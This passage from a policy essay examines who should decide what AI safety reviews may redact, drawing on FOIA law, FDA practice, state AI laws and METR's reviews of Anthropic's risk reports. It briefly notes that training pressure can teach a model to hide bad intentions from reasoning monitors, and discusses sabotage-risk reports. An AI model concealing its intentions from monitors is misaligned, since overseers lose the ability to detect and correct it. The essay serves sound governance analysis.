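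A law for AI hearings would first have to define hazardous details narrowly. The NSABB report of November 2012 offers a starting point. It lists four signs that a flu study may need limits on publication:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defenses are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the research with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

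The board thought a study might need limits even if it showed only some of these signs. For AI, Congress could require all four, replacing "virus" with any serious means of attack, to stop officials from withholding a result merely because it was alarming. The definition should also exclude test scores, the wording of thresholds and disagreements among graders, unless publishing them would reveal an actual method.

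To exempt hazardous details from FOIA, a new law would have to cite the act's third exemption, a requirement since 2009, and either forbid disclosure or specify what an agency may withhold. Such a law could also justify closing meetings where those details are discussed, because the open-meetings law has its own exemption for information that another statute protects. The nuclear committee used that exemption to close its security discussions. An agency that modeled its rules on the FDA's would have to add hazardous details to the list of subjects for closed sessions.

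The FDA's rules on sharing records would need another change. If the commissioner chooses to release an exempt record to one member of the public, anyone else who asks can have it too. The agency can avoid this by sharing the record only with its consultants or committee members, or by revealing it privately in a legal proceeding. An AI law could extend these exceptions to critics who had passed a background check and to defenders who needed a particular detail to protect a hospital or power station. The government would have to settle the export rules for foreign experts in advance to avoid repeating the delay over the flu papers.

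Secrecy should also end when it is no longer useful. The biosecurity board suggested delaying publication of some findings until tested defenses were widely available. An AI agency could similarly withhold the details of a cyberattack until most users had installed a fix. A method for making a pathogen might have to stay secret much longer, because a vaccine can take years to develop.

A FOIA exemption lets the government refuse a request, but it does not stop a developer, reviewer or critic from posting the same material online. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that a policy adopted in 2012 let federal agencies classify research, withdraw its funding or ask scientists to redact their results voluntarily. Withdrawing a grant would mean little to a large AI company. The law would therefore need to impose enforceable secrecy duties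 on everyone who received the closed papers. Banning a developer from publishing its own research could face a free-speech challenge, so it might be easier to make secrecy a condition of taking part in the review.

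## Who should decide what the public does not see

Someone has to apply even a narrow definition of hazardous details to each passage. The developer knows the material best, but it may want to delete results that would embarrass it. A reader who sees only a blank space cannot tell whether the deleted passage was hazardous or just embarrassing.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

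The number matters because, under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if the pace of progress doubles, AI plausibly caused much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but people who read only that statement would have been more confident than the company was.

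### How the Supreme Court made secrecy easier to claim

A developer can defend a redaction as protecting either the public or its business, and a 2019 Supreme Court ruling made the business argument easier to win. The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. The department refused to say, and the newspaper sued in 2011.

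FOIA lets an agency withhold "confidential" business information but does not define the word. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would probably cause its owner substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper sought government data about stores. The trial judge thought the stores might suffer some harm, but not substantial harm, and ruled for the newspaper. Gorsuch (2019), writing for six justices, rejected that test. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The other three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

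Suppose an AI developer gives an agency test results showing that its safeguards failed one time in five. Competitors could do little with that number, so under the old standard the agency would probably have had to release it. Now the agency might be able to withhold it simply because the developer had kept it private and the agency had promised to do the same.

The FDA's 2008 guidance still applies the old test when a sponsor wants to withhold something the agency normally publishes, such as a summary of side effects. But the guidance cannot override the Supreme Court's reading of FOIA, so a sponsor could now argue that it doesn't have to show any harm.

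The FDA can reasonably reply that it tells sponsors in advance that it generally publishes these summaries, so they cannot easily claim to have submitted them under an assurance of privacy. However, the Court did not decide whether information loses its protection without that assurance. Companies do not always contest disclosure. Moderna, for example, left even its unfavorable results unredacted.

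An AI agency could announce before any review that it will publish test scores and safeguard failure rates. A law requiring publication would be safer, because the agency would not have to depend on how courts answer a question the Supreme Court left open.

### The blacked-out résumés

Agencies sometimes redact too much even when no company has asked them to. The FDA posts its committee members' résumés so that outsiders can judge their qualifications and look for bias, but it used to black out parts of them first. According to BioSpace's *FDA Sued for Not Disclosing More Info on the Experts*, Public Citizen complained that the missing details included the dates of members' degrees, the names of their colleagues and mentors, and the size of grants from private companies.

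Michael Carome, who directed Public Citizen's health research group, also sat on an FDA committee. The agency redacted his résumé, blacking out his military awards and the amount of a grant from the National Kidney Foundation.

Public Citizen asked the FDA in early 2014 to stop redacting advisory committee members' CVs. The agency refused later that year, explaining that it redacted certain information categorically, according to MassDevice's *Public Citizen Foundation sues FDA over advisory committee CVs*. The group sued in April 2016, calling the practice "arbitrary and capricious", as Mezher (2016) reported in *Public Citizen Sues FDA Over Redacted Advisory Committee Info*.

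In February 2017, the FDA agreed to publish advisory committee members' résumés without redactions. Members now sign a form consenting to publication and stating that their résumé contains nothing confidential (FDAnews' *FDA to Post Unredacted Advisory Committee CVs, Following Public Citizen Lawsuit* (2017)). The change settled Public Citizen's lawsuit and should also save the agency work, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Gets Out Of The Redaction Business*.

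Recovering the redacted details took three years. They were mostly harmless, and readers would need some of them, such as the company grants, to spot a conflict of interest. An AI agency that redacted by category could make the same mistake, for example by deleting every sentence that names a pathogen.

### What state laws let developers delete

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows redactions on the same grounds but only if they are "necessary", according to another law firm, Davis Polk.

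In both states, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and reports as identical.

The developer initially decides whether a redaction is necessary. The December 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law instead follows California's approach, under which the developer keeps the unredacted text. An official in either state who doubted a redaction would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to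 see the removed text.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lied about why it had redacted something could face a penalty, but only if the attorney general suspected the lie. New York's financial regulator, which oversees the RAISE Act, can write further rules and may consider more reporting or publication requirements (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It could use that power to demand the unredacted text in some cases.

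Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and pass a conflict-of-interest check. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

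The audit will bring an outsider into the company, but the auditor will check only whether the developer complies with its own framework. A developer with a vague framework might pass while publishing very little. The developer also hires the auditor, and the public will see only the redacted report.

Illinois also gives employees ways to object. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, and covered employees can call a state hotline. An employee who has read the full text may be the first person to notice that a redaction labeled "public safety" hides an embarrassing score.

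### What METR saw

The best evidence on whether AI redactions are fair comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's unpublished material five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full risk report, internal documents and answers from staff | Checked it for confidential information and changed nothing |
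| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | The full risk report, a draft internal review and written answers | Could veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
| April 2026, on automated research | Survey questions, some monitoring results and an internal review | Could veto it; removed nothing |
| October 2026, on misaligned AI | The internal risk report only | Could veto it; removed nothing |
| November 2026, on the pace of research | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

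For the first two reviews, METR assessed what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, and whether the redactions fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public. It also considered whether the redactions affected any point on which METR and Anthropic disagreed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. Most of them covered how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data. But METR thought readers needed to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

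Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and Anthropic labeled four of them as intellectual property. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

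A check of redactions alone would have missed the problem METR found in April, because nothing in the relevant section of Anthropic's risk report was redacted. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed it met that threshold. Five had initially given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR disclosed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

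The October review was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on what Anthropic had written in the internal version of the report.

In November, METR had far more access and could publish less of what it learned. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

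Anthropic described the redacted material as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might give that reason to protect its lead or because it feared that faster rivals would make AI more dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions existed and to list important evidence it could not discuss.

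These reviews do not show Anthropic using redactions to hide a bad result, but Anthropic selects its own reviewers. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the company's board, has had to approve their selection and can also request a review (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review whenever the trust requests one, though that review can stay private. Without a request, the policy requires a review only when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an estimate just below two can also keep this requirement from applying. In this case, Anthropic gave METR access anyway.

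Other arrangements have been weaker. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could withdraw partway through without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress objected that Anthropic would not give them the information they had requested about three incidents, and asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

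### Four possible deciders

The developer, a reviewer it hires, a government agency or a court could have the final word on a redaction.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Immediate | Knows the model and its own secrets best | May hide embarrassing results |
| Contracted reviewer | Weeks to months | Strong on testing, but may lack specialists in weapons | Wants to look independent, but also wants access next time |
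| Agency | Weeks, if the law sets a deadline | Depends on its staff and access | Gets more blame for a leak than for excess secrecy |
| Court | Months to years | Relies on the two sides' experts | Has little stake in the result |

The developer has to propose the redactions, because nobody else could find every trade secret in time. Employees who see the full risk report provide some check on those redactions. Anthropic shares its full report with at least 200 employees, though until July 2026 its policy was to share it with all staff who had regular clearance.

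A contracted reviewer can test the developer's reasons for redacting material, as METR did, but cannot overrule the developer. METR acknowledged in April that it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A reviewer with METR's skills might therefore need help judging whether a redacted laboratory step was dangerous, though it could judge whether a redacted survey result was embarrassing.

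An agency could overrule the developer quickly. The FDA gives its final answer on a sponsor's redactions 14 business days after receiving them, and CAISI's testers already see the results of their own evaluations. The main worry is that an agency will withhold too much, as the FDA did with the résumés. The White House has withheld even the procedure for its AI reviews.

A court is the best protection against an agency and a developer that both prefer secrecy. A judge can read the disputed pages in private and has no product to sell. But courts can be slow. The Celebrex ruling came a year after Public Citizen sued the FDA, and the *Argus Leader* waited almost eight years before losing its case. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks, so by the time a court ruled on a model's records, few people might still be using the model.

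The strongest arrangement would have the agency decide what to withhold by a fixed deadline, after reading the developer's reasons and an outside reviewer's written opinion. The developer or a member of the public could then appeal to a court. During an appeal, the agency would keep suspected hazardous details secret, because nobody could undo a mistaken release. It would publish scores and failure rates immediately unless they revealed a method of attack.

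It would be dangerous to copy the FDA rule that lets a sponsor remove a passage after the agency refuses to redact it. FDA reviewers still have the full application, but an AI agency might have no equivalent. If a developer could withdraw an embarrassing test, the committee might never learn that the test took place.
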